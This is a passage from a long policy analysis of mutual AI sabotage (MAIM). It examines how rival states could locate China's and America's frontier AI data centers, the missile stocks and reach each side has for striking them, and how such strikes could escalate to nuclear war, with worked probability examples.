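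Building a much larger successor from scratch would be harder. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China doesn't need as many chips as the United States, only enough to train frontier models. It compares China's supply with an xAI training run that used about 100,000 chips. In the example above, China would still have 350,000 H100-equivalents after losing 90 percent of its stock, more than enough for a run of that size if it could combine them. But CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, so the surviving tenth would then be too small even if the sites were perfectly connected.

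## Finding and identifying a rival's frontier AI work

Before striking a dangerous AI project, an attacker would have to find out where the rival's large data centers are, which of them the leading project uses, what the project is training there, and how close the model is to doing whatever the attacker fears. Outsiders have made good progress on locating the data centers using only public information, but even the people building the model may not know how close it is to the feared capability.

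| | Satellite images | Power and construction records | Chip sales and shipments | Intercepted messages and human sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the large sites? | Very good | Good where governments publish them | Reveal missing chips, but rarely an address | Useful for hidden sites |
| Which does the leading project use? | Almost no help | Sometimes name the owner | Often name the buyer, not the user | Good |
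| What is it training? | Show only whether a site is running | Little, without a meter on site | Rough limit on the size of a run | Good, if the source is close enough |
| How close is it? | No help | No help | A guess based on total compute | Best available, but insiders may be wrong |

### Where the large data centers are

Epoch AI finds most of its leads in news reports, company announcements and social media. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers then check satellite images for backup generators, an electrical substation and cooling equipment with rows of fans. Few warehouses or factories have all three. While studying a Meta site in an Ohio business park, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

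Epoch AI's researchers estimate a site's power from the type, size and number of its cooling units, and its computing capacity from the chips its owner was probably installing at the time. In theory, the cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. But it has made bigger mistakes, such as misidentifying the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculating 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

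Epoch AI is much less sure how much is missing from its list. It estimates that the list covers a little under half of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

Analysts can also use satellite images to check companies' claims. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had finished the steel structures of a new site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image from earlier that month that shows unfinished foundations.

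An intelligence agency has better satellites than Epoch AI can hire, but it would still have trouble finding small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It cites an image-recognition program that found every site above that size in its test sample and none below it. At about 1 megawatt, a data center's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

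Chip records can narrow estimates of how much computing power is hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. Huawei's Horinger campus is within that range.

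The records can be false. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee that smugglers who had sent Nvidia servers to China prepared for an inspection by copying the serial numbers onto other servers, so that the missing ones would appear to be in place.

A large AI data center's electricity use is hard to hide, but it is easy to mistake for that of another industrial site. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and that its transmission lines are visible from space. Aluminum smelters have similar power lines, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every smelter to make sure nobody has converted it into a secret data center. An attacker would not have that access.

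### Whose project is inside, and what it is doing

Ownership is a poor guide to whose model is being trained at a site. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 in Tennessee, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and names Google DeepMind as the likely user, but marks that identification as "speculative". Both sites are in the United States, where companies file public permits and reporters investigate. An attacker would face many more unknowns in China. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024.

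Outsiders can often tell whether a building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for water vapor above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and the colored smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images. Heat is another clue. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal image detailed enough to show activity across a large campus. The campus was a bitcoin mine, so heat alone does not identify AI work.

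A chip count also does not measure how heavily the chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that 10 to 30 percent of China's installed AI compute is operating at a given moment. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the final estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Horinger's capacity.

Training leaves a pattern in a data center's power use. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a program that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter at the facility. In simulations with an operator who was not trying to hide, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It has not been tested on data from a real facility,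 and it can mistake other work with a similar rhythm for training. The meter has to be on site and take at least two readings a second. Inspectors could install one under a treaty, but an attacker would need a spy or a hacked meter.

Even a reliable way to detect training would not show what a site is for. IFP's *The H20 Problem* points out that developers also use inference to build models, for example to produce training data. A data center running inference might be serving customers or helping to build the next model, and it could switch between the two without any visible change to the building.

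### How close the model is to a dangerous threshold

The best evidence of a model's abilities is inside the company that built it, in test results, researchers' messages and the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that American AI developers are often relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Chinese companies work closely with their government and are probably harder to penetrate. Beijing may therefore know more about American projects than Washington does about Chinese ones.

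*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists spies, leaks and whistleblowers among the ways to check for secret AI work, and estimates that these methods could be ready within a year. But human sources can lie or make mistakes. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied heavily on claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made them up.

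Even an honest source who knew a new model's test scores might not know whether it could design a weapon that would upset the nuclear balance. The company would probably have to try the model on that task to find out.

### The observability problem

MAIM, the proposal that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither can see well enough.

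Arnold's main objection is that governments track chips and data centers, when a better algorithm can matter as much and leave no physical trace. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

Progress might also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or spread across too many laboratories for them to watch. Better spying would help, but the rival can't easily tell a spy monitoring its progress from one stealing its methods, so Arnold thinks the spying could raise tensions.

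Because of these problems, a government might miss a breakthrough and do nothing until the rival was already dominant. Or it might see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that in most forecasts, AI systems doing their own research would need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond. Governments could also reduce mistakes by agreeing on inspections and starting with milder forms of sabotage, which would warn the rival before anyone used force.

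This argument is a good defense of inspections and a reasonable answer to anyone who blames MAIM for a danger that already exists. It is much less useful to a president deciding whether to bomb a data center. Inspections would need the rival's consent, and a missile strike could not be undone if the president had mistaken a cloud service for a superintelligence project.

The time available to detect and respond to a violation may also shrink as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development in which the country that is behind could secretly resume work. At the start of the pause, that country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, whose own work is paused. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have kept adding chips. If detecting and confirming the violation took four months (an invented figure), the time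 left to respond would fall from eight months to less than two.

### One site, two conclusions

Suppose a Chinese company finishes a very large data center. Within six weeks, thermal images show the whole site running. The company stops renting chips to outside customers, and several of its best-known researchers stop publishing. The United States and Britain share all this evidence. American analysts conclude that China has begun the training run that will produce superintelligence, while British analysts think the company is about to launch a popular new product.

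Both governments could be reasoning correctly. Suppose they agree that the evidence is four times as likely if the dangerous run has begun as if it hasn't. Before seeing it, the Americans put the chance of such a run at 20 percent, perhaps because their own laboratories expect superintelligence soon, while the British put it at 2 percent. By Bayes' rule, each government multiplies its starting odds by four. The American odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 percent, and the British odds from 1:49 to 4:49, or about 8 percent.

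Now suppose a source inside the company says that the dangerous run has begun. If such a source is right nine times out of ten, and its errors are independent of the other evidence, the report multiplies the odds that the run has begun by nine.

| Estimated chance of a dangerous run | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 20% | 2% |
| After the images and company news | 50% | 8% |
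| After the source's report | 90% | 42% |

In the earlier worked example of preventive war, a state always preferred to wait if the chance of a breakthrough was below about 14 percent. After seeing the images, Britain puts the chance below that level and the United States puts it far above. They disagree because they held different beliefs about AI before they looked at the site, so more pictures of the same building would do little to reduce their disagreement.

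False alarms also become more likely as governments watch more sites. If each of 250 sites had a hypothetical 1 percent chance per year of appearing, by coincidence, to host a dangerous run, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 92 percent. Watching sites more often can also mislead analysts. In 2002 American analysts thought that activity at suspected Iraqi chemical weapons sites had increased. A presidential commission later found that American satellites had been photographing the sites more often, which may have accounted for the apparent increase.

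### What AI tools could change

Epoch AI already uses AI tools to search permit databases for data centers. An intelligence agency could use such tools to search far more images and intercepted messages than its staff could review. Automatically searching a whole country for data centers is harder than recognizing one in a selected image. The Federation of American Scientists considers such searches mostly conceptual so far, partly because other industrial sites look similar to data centers.

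Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also inspect a rival's project from the inside. Such a system would read the code and report only whether the project was breaking an agreed limit, without passing on any secrets that a human inspector might remember. Both countries would have to trust it, and neither would want to use a system the other had built.

The same technology could help a government hide its progress. Arnold thinks China might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced, and that AI could make the deception more convincing. Automation could also leave spies with fewer sources, because if AI agents did most of a laboratory's research, fewer people would know enough to leak anything important.

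AI tools will probably help most with finding large buildings, which is already the easiest part of finding a rival's frontier AI work. They may help less with judging how capable a model is, because the rival can also use AI to conceal that.

### Finding out whether a strike worked

Satellite images would soon show whether a bombed data center had stopped running, but not how many chips had survived, which is why outsiders still disagree about the damage to Yandex's supercomputers. The attacker would also need to know how much training progress had been lost. If the project had saved a recent copy of the partly trained weights at another site, it could resume training from that copy once it had enough chips.

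If no new model appeared for a long time after a strike, that would be little evidence that the strike had worked. Suppose the attacker had expected the rival to finish its model in 6 to 18 months, and hoped that a strike would delay it by six months. If no model had appeared after a year, the strike might have worked, or the project might have taken that long anyway. The rival might also have finished the model and kept it secret.

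The attacker might also lose its best sources after the strike. The rival would look for spies, change how its researchers communicated and move work to less visible sites. Iran similarly shut inspectors out of its damaged nuclear facilities after June 2025. When the attacker had to decide whether to strike again, it could know less about the project than it did before the first strike.

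## Reaching targets inside a great power's homeland

An attacker that knew exactly which data centers to hit would still have to get weapons to them. The United States could probably hit one Chinese data center without using nuclear weapons, but it would have to fight a major war to disable China's whole AI program and keep it disabled. China would find it even harder to do the same to the United States.

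### Two claims about what is possible

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that threats to bomb a rival's AI program are not credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

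These claims are compatible because Hendrycks and colleagues are discussing a single project at a very large site, while Mazarr means a whole national program. Hendrycks and colleagues put a large attack on many data centers at the top of their escalation ladder, so they don't regard it as a limited act either.

Evidence from 2026 supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim about single sites. Iranian drones, which are far slower than hypersonic missiles, shut down Amazon's data centers in the Gulf for months. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* reports that American and allied forces stopped most of Iran's missiles and drones, but enough got through to damage bases extensively, so a high interception rate does not guarantee that any single site will survive.

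Air defenses can sometimes protect a target from very fast missiles. Since 2023, Ukrainian crews using the American Patriot system have shot down several Russian Kinzhal missiles, which Russia calls hypersonic. But a Patriot battery protects only a small area, and interceptors are scarce.

The argument also assumes that the attacker has suitable missiles within range. China's best-known hypersonic missile can fly roughly 2,000 kilometers, far enough to reach Taiwan and Japan but not the United States. The United States has only recently begun to deploy its own hypersonic missiles, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that each would cost about $41 million. Slower weapons could also destroy a data center if they got close enough, so distance and air defenses matter more than speed.

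Mazarr's figure of hundreds of targets may be too high, since causing a long delay took several dozen in the simulation of attacks on AI hardware. The number of targets alone would not stop the United States. American forces hit more than 12,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, according to Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*. But Iran had weak air defenses, and American forces had many bases nearby.

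### American reach into China

The United States has about 140 long-range bombers, of which about 20 are stealth aircraft designed to avoid radar. Its ships and submarines carry cruise missiles, and it has air bases in Japan, South Korea and Guam. In June 2025 seven stealth bombers flew from Missouri to bomb Iran's nuclear sites and back without landing. More than 125 American aircraft took part in the operation. Israel had spent over a week destroying Iran's air defenses, and American commanders knew of no shots fired at the bombers.

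China's defenses are much stronger. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* calls them "formidable", especially early in a war, and predicts that they will keep American ships and aircraft too far away to use short-range weapons. That is a serious problem because the American arsenal has long consisted mainly of short-range weapons for fighters that can enter enemy airspace (CNAS 2026).

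Many Chinese data centers are also far inland. Since 2022 the government has encouraged companies to build them in western and northern regions, where electricity is cheap, and some are about 1,000 kilometers from the sea. The United States could reach those only with long-range missiles or with aircraft able to survive a long flight over defended territory.

CSIS describes nearby American bases in Japan, Guam and the Philippines as highly vulnerable to Chinese missiles and drones, with too few hardened shelters for aircraft and fuel. Submarines are safer because China still has difficulty finding them, and they did great damage to Chinese ships in CSIS's war games. But a submarine carries a limited number of missiles and has to return to port to reload.

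These assessments suggest that the United States could hit some Chinese data centers, particularly in a surprise attack, but they give much less reason to expect that it could hit nearly all of them.

### Several dozen targets, more than once

Suppose China's program depended on 40 equally important sites, and the attacker needed to disable at least 36 of them to remove 90 percent of its capacity. If each attack had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the attacker would have a 63 percent chance of disabling enough sites. If the chance of success at each site fell to 80 percent, the chance of disabling enough of them would fall to about 8 percent. A modest improvement in China's defenses could defeat the plan even if most attacks still succeeded.

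The attacker could hit the surviving sites again, but without surprise. It would also have to strike again as China repaired buildings and installed new chips. In June 2025 the United States used about 75 precision weapons on three Iranian nuclear sites, an average of 25 each. At that rate, hitting 40 sites once would take 1,000 weapons, and hitting them four times in a year would take 4,000. The real number could be far lower, because data centers are not buried as some of Iran's nuclear plants were, or far higher, because Chinese defenses would shoot down some of the missiles.

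If China responded to a strike by invading Taiwan, the long-range missiles already fired at data centers would be unavailable to defend the island. In several CSIS war games about Taiwan, American forces trying to stop an invasion used up some types of these missiles within the first week, even with none set aside for data centers. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* similarly expects stocks of critical precision weapons to run out within weeks in an intense war with China.

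The United States has plenty of ordinary bombs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) reports that the war with Iran did not deplete them, and that only advanced interceptors and weapons fired from a safe distance are in short supply. If American aircraft could fly freely over China, they could keep bombing data centers for as long as the president wanted, but the United States would first have to destroy much of China's air force and air defenses. Mazarr's claim is therefore convincing for a limited strike, and less certain for a long war that the United States was winning.

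### What the Iran war did to American stocks

The exact size of American munitions stocks is secret, so outside estimates vary. The *July 2026 Munitions Report* (2026) from JINSA, a Washington think tank, compares the stocks that remained with what JINSA thinks the United States needs. It sets the requirement at roughly 3.5 times what American forces used in the first 39 days of the war, so dividing the requirement by 3.5 gives the approximate amounts used.

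| Weapon | Used in 39 days (approximate) | Left | JINSA's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk, a cruise missile fired from ships and submarines | 850 | 2,250 | 2,975 |
| JASSM-ER, a cruise missile fired from aircraft | 1,100 | 1,500 | 3,850 |
| PAC-3, a Patriot interceptor | 1,200 | 1,100 | 4,200 |
| THAAD, an interceptor for ballistic missiles | 200 | 184 | 700 |

JINSA calls the remaining stocks small fractions of what the country needs. That is fair for the interceptors, but the Tomahawk stock is about three-quarters of the requirement. The two types of cruise missile total 3,750, slightly fewer than the hypothetical year of attacks on data centers would use.

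In September the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed a munitions shortfall and reported that the military had used $22.3 billion worth of munitions by the end of June, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). President Trump has insisted that stocks are full. CSIS argues that the shortage predates the Iran war, because the United States had for years lacked enough munitions for a long conflict with China.

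In *Munition Inventories*, a CSIS analysis, Park (2026) found that by November some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short. In *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*, Fletcher (2026) explains that American forces might have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles (about 480 kilometers). Those weapons would be much less useful against Chinese sites far from the coast.

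The shortage of interceptors also limits the United States' ability to attack. A president who bombed China would have to expect China to fire missiles at American bases in Asia. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Pentagon had already moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and that Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a lack of interceptors. China could retaliate with many more missiles than Iran could.

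Replacing the missiles will take years, since CSIS estimates that a Tomahawk or JASSM takes about three years to produce. Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the Tomahawk stock will not return to its prewar level until late 2030 or early 2031. By the earlier replacement calculation, a country that lost 90 percent of its AI chips could regain its old total in about eight months if deliveries continued. China could not import chips so freely, but it might still rebuild faster than the United States could replace its missiles.

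According to Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026), the United States still had enough other important munitions to continue the war with Iran if one or more critical types ran out. The depleted stocks matter more for a future war against a stronger enemy in the western Pacific.

Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* argues that the shortages are highly unlikely to cause deterrence of a great-power war to fail. That may well be right, since China would still have to fear a long war and American nuclear weapons. But destroying several dozen sites inside China, and striking them again whenever China repairs them, would take much more than deterring a Chinese attack does.

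### Why China faces the harder task

The Chinese coast is about 10,000 kilometers from California, and China has no bases near the American mainland.

| | United States attacking China | China attacking the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby bases | Japan, South Korea, Guam and the Philippines | None |
| Bombers | Can reach China from the American mainland with refueling | Can't reach most of the United States and return |
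| Conventional missiles | Many within reach of eastern China, fewer for the interior | Mostly limited to Asia and the western Pacific |
| Defenses | Dense and modern, especially near the coast | Thin over most of the country |

China has built its conventional forces mainly to fight in its own region. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the longest-range conventional missile China was developing could fly 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. At the upper end, it could reach Alaska, Hawaii and the northwestern corner of the mainland United States, but most American data centers would be out of range. The Pentagon also said that China might be exploring conventional missiles with intercontinental range, which would remove much of the protection that distance gives those data centers if China built them in large numbers.

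China has missiles that can reach the whole United States, but they carry nuclear warheads. It could put conventional warheads on some of them, but American officials would have no reliable way to tell which kind a missile carried before it landed.

Chinese bombers would need refueling or bases closer to the United States. In July 2024 two of them flew near Alaska with Russian bombers, reportedly after taking off from a Russian airfield. Russian help would shorten the distance but make Russia a participant in an attack on the United States. Chinese submarines could bring missiles closer, but they would have to cross the Pacific undetected and could not easily reload.

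Distance protects American data centers better than air defenses do. The United States keeps 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to stop a small long-range missile attack from North Korea. It has far less protection against cruise missiles, except around Washington. Trump announced a national missile shield called Golden Dome in 2025, but building it will take years. If Chinese forces could bring conventional missiles within range, many American sites would be easier to hit than sites in China.

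Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, think locating data centers inside the United States or China protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. But they advise military planners to consider how to defend a few dozen very large campuses if much of the economy comes to depend on them. One proposed campus, in Texas, would have 11 gigawatts of power, more than ten times as much as today's largest data center.

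China would also have to hit more targets, because the United States has far more AI compute. But it could instead strike Taiwan's chip factories, which are less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese mainland and within range of a very large number of Chinese missiles. Destroying them would slow American AI without striking the United States, though only gradually, and it would reduce China's own chip supply.

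Some American companies also use data centers elsewhere in Asia. Vogt and Kollars doubt that China would attack Malaysia, where many companies are building data centers, but suggest that in a regional war Beijing might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to them.

### Sabotage and drones launched from inside the country

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia. One base was more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Less than two weeks later, Israel used drones hidden inside Iran to attack air defenses and missile launchers at the start of its bombing campaign.

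These attacks show that distance and national air defenses can't fully protect an important site. That matters most for China, because it has few other non-nuclear ways to attack the American mainland. Foreigners can travel and do business in the United States with less government surveillance than in China, so American agents would probably find it much harder to prepare a large secret operation in China than Chinese agents would in the United States.

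However, bombers are unusually good targets for small drones. The ones Ukraine hit were parked in the open, and Russia no longer makes some of the types it lost. A few small explosions are more likely to interrupt a large data center's work than to destroy most of its chips, and the owner can buy more chips. The Ukrainian operation also took about 18 months to prepare. An attacker could hardly expect to repeat it every few months, since the defender would look for more drones and tighten security at other sites.

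Some saboteurs would not need drones. Delaney considers unattributed sabotage more likely than missile strikes, and suggests that China might secretly hire American criminals to damage data centers or the services they depend on. Russia has used similar methods in Europe. In 2024, men working for its Wagner mercenary group burned a London warehouse storing goods for Ukraine. The fire caused about £1 million of damage, and British police soon caught them.

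Sabotage might delay one project at a critical moment, especially if the attacker could keep its role secret. But disabling a national program this way would require agents near dozens of sites. If they all acted at once, the victim would have little doubt that a foreign government was responsible, and if they acted one at a time, the first few attacks would put the remaining sites on alert.

Drones launched from inside a country could do more as part of a larger attack than on their own. If they damaged some of China's air defenses, as Israel's did in Iran, American aircraft and missiles would have a better chance of reaching data centers. But China is about six times the size of Iran and has many more defenses to replace any it lost. The United States would still need enough missiles to strike the data centers repeatedly and enough interceptors to protect its own bases from China's response.

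## How a strike could lead to great-power war

An American strike on a few Chinese data centers could be over within hours, but China would decide whether the fighting ended there. Bombing a nuclear power's homeland could lead to escalation through a deliberate decision, a misunderstanding or an accident.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, sorts escalation into three kinds by intent. In deliberate escalation, a government takes a step that it knows its enemy will regard as a serious expansion of the conflict. In inadvertent escalation, the government acts intentionally but doesn't realize the enemy will see the act that way. In accidental escalation, nobody in charge intended the act, as when a missile goes astray or a pilot misunderstands an order.

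Suppose the United States destroys two data centers in northern China one night. The president announces that the operation is finished and that the United States doesn't want a war.

China's leaders would be under great pressure to retaliate. The most proportionate response would be to destroy two American data centers, but China has very few conventional weapons that can reach them. A cyberattack might look weak to a public that had watched China's data centers burn. Missiles fired at American bases on Guam or in Japan would kill American troops, and an attack on the bases in Japan would also bring an ally into the conflict. The American president would then have to choose between accepting those deaths and attacking China again. Both governments would be escalating deliberately, though each could believe it was only responding to the other.

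Inadvertent escalation could begin before any missile reached a data center. American planners might first want to destroy Chinese radars, communications and air defenses to protect their aircraft, and they would regard this as a routine part of a limited operation. But Chinese commanders might depend on some of the same radars and communications for warning of an attack on their nuclear forces. China has also built one of its three large fields of missile silos in Inner Mongolia, where Horinger and several other big AI sites are located. Chinese leaders could therefore mistake the start of a raid on data centers for an attempt to destroy China's nuclear forces.

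China might then move its mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases to keep them safe. American satellites would see the launchers moving, just as they would if China were preparing to fire. Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described this danger in the 1980s, when he warned that a conventional war in Europe could threaten Soviet nuclear forces without NATO intending it. The problem has since become harder in one respect, because China's DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American forces hunting for the launchers that were attacking Guam might therefore destroy part of China's nuclear arsenal.

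Accidents have happened in much calmer conditions:

- On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, an American spy plane on a flight to the North Pole strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went to escort it home.
- In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government blamed faulty targeting information, but many people in China still believe the attack was deliberate.
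- In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan limited its response to protests and demands for an explanation.

None of these accidents led to a war. But in 1999 and 2022 the countries involved were not fighting each other, so it was believable that the strike was an accident. If an American missile aimed at a data center hit an apartment block or a nuclear base, China would already be under attack and would have much less reason to believe that the missile had hit the wrong target by accident.

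The president's announcement that the operation was over might not help much either. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a private crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A simulation is weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but restraint should have been somewhat easier to recognize in this one than after a real strike, since nobody had been killed and the participants had no troops to protect.

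Real leaders may also be unable to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers, and China refused.

### Why China might expect more attacks

Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt that a strike was over. They would know, as American officials would, that destroying one or two sites would delay China's AI program only briefly, and that seriously holding it back would require strikes on several dozen targets, repeated as China rebuilt. If they expected those strikes, they would have a reason to attack American bases and ships immediately, while their missiles were still intact.

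A strike would also change what China expected from peace. Before the strike, China might be a few months behind and hoping to catch up. Afterward, it would have lost part of its compute while American companies continued to train new models. This would put China in the position of the declining state in Fearon's theory, facing a worse settlement every year. Chinese leaders would probably also value an AI lead at least as highly as the United States, which had judged it worth a war.

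Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, responded to the reports about Stokes with a threat that China would retaliate beyond the Asia-Pacific by firing missiles at the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese news report *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土* from SETN. Hu is known for belligerent commentary and holds no government post, so his threat is not Chinese policy. But carrying it out would risk nuclear war, because American officials could not tell whether an approaching missile carried a nuclear warhead.

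The United States would probably react at least as strongly to an attack on its own territory. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, the country began a 20-year war in Afghanistan within a month. A strike on a data center would kill far fewer people, perhaps none if the attacker gave a warning, which would make restraint easier. But the attacker would be a nuclear-armed government, and Americans would wonder what it planned to hit next.

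Stokes and William Hartung, the arms analyst who called such strikes reckless, disagree about whether the idea deserves study, but both warn that a strike could lead to war between the United States and China.

### What nuclear doctrine says about such an attack

No nuclear power has publicly said how it would respond to the bombing of an AI data center. Nuclear powers' doctrines do cover conventional attacks on important infrastructure, though usually in vague terms.

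**The United States** has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances", which could include major non-nuclear attacks on American or allied civilians or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces and their warning systems. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, take this to include a cyberattack that did enough damage, and think a missile strike on a data center would probably be even riskier. The Biden administration's 2022 review left out the examples but kept the reference to extreme circumstances.

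Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has said that the United States will focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to deal with the risk of nuclear escalation in a conventional war. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes this as an example of governments turning to deterrence instead of cooperation. Limited options might let a president avoid choosing between surrender and an all-out nuclear attack, but they would also make the first use of a nuclear weapon easier to order.

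**China** has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. Taken literally, this pledge rules out a nuclear response to any conventional strike. But the Pentagon has judged in recent reports that China would probably consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or had effects comparable to those of a nuclear strike.

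A Chinese military textbook from 2004 also discusses when China might threaten to lower its threshold for nuclear use. Its examples include conventional attacks on nuclear power stations, large dams and major cities. Some scholars read the passage as a plan for issuing warnings, with no intention of using nuclear weapons first. An attack on a single data center would be much less severe than any of these examples. A campaign against several dozen sites would probably also have to destroy air defenses across much of the country, and would be much closer to them in severity.

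**Russia's** current doctrine, published in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also covers attacks on important state or military facilities if losing them would prevent Russia's nuclear forces from responding. Previously, a conventional attack had to threaten the existence of the state.

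Russia's behavior has been more cautious than its doctrine. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and in October 2026 it shut down several of Russia's most important data centers. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. Its doctrine allows a nuclear response in some circumstances but does not require one, and its leaders evidently did not think these losses were worth a nuclear war. They might judge an American attack differently, because the United States could follow it with a far larger one.

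Russia could also be the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia is years behind in AI but has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove the danger of a Russian attack.

The agreements that might help contain a nuclear crisis have weakened. Perry World House notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. China never joined the treaty, and it tested another missile in the Pacific in July.

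### How much risk a government might accept

The worked example of preventive war shows roughly how small the nuclear risk would have to be. Controlling the whole stake forever was worth 10. A strike that delayed a shift in power that was sure to happen by two periods was worth about 1.36, compared with 1 for accepting the rival's concession, so it made sense only if the attacker's losses from it were below about 0.36. If a nuclear war meant a loss of 100, the chance of one would have to be below about 0.36 percent, even if the strike caused no other losses. If the strike delayed the shift by ten periods instead of two, it would be worth about 3.43, which is 2.43 more than the concession, and the limit would rise to about 2.4 percent.

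A government that expected to lose everything, however, could have reason to accept a large risk of nuclear war for a small improvement in its prospects. Suppose it thought there was a 50 percent chance that a rival's superintelligence would be as disastrous for it as a nuclear war, and that a strike would reduce this to 40 percent. It would then do better to strike as long as the chance of the strike leading to nuclear war was below one in six. At exactly one in six, its total chance of disaster would be 1/6 + 5/6 × 40 percent, or 50 percent, the same as if it didn't strike.

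Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 for similar reasons. That summer, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands had cut off most of Japan's oil, and the Japanese navy had reserves for perhaps two years. Several Japanese leaders doubted that their country could win a long war against the United States, but the government expected Japan to grow weaker every month and thought the alternative to war was to give up its empire.

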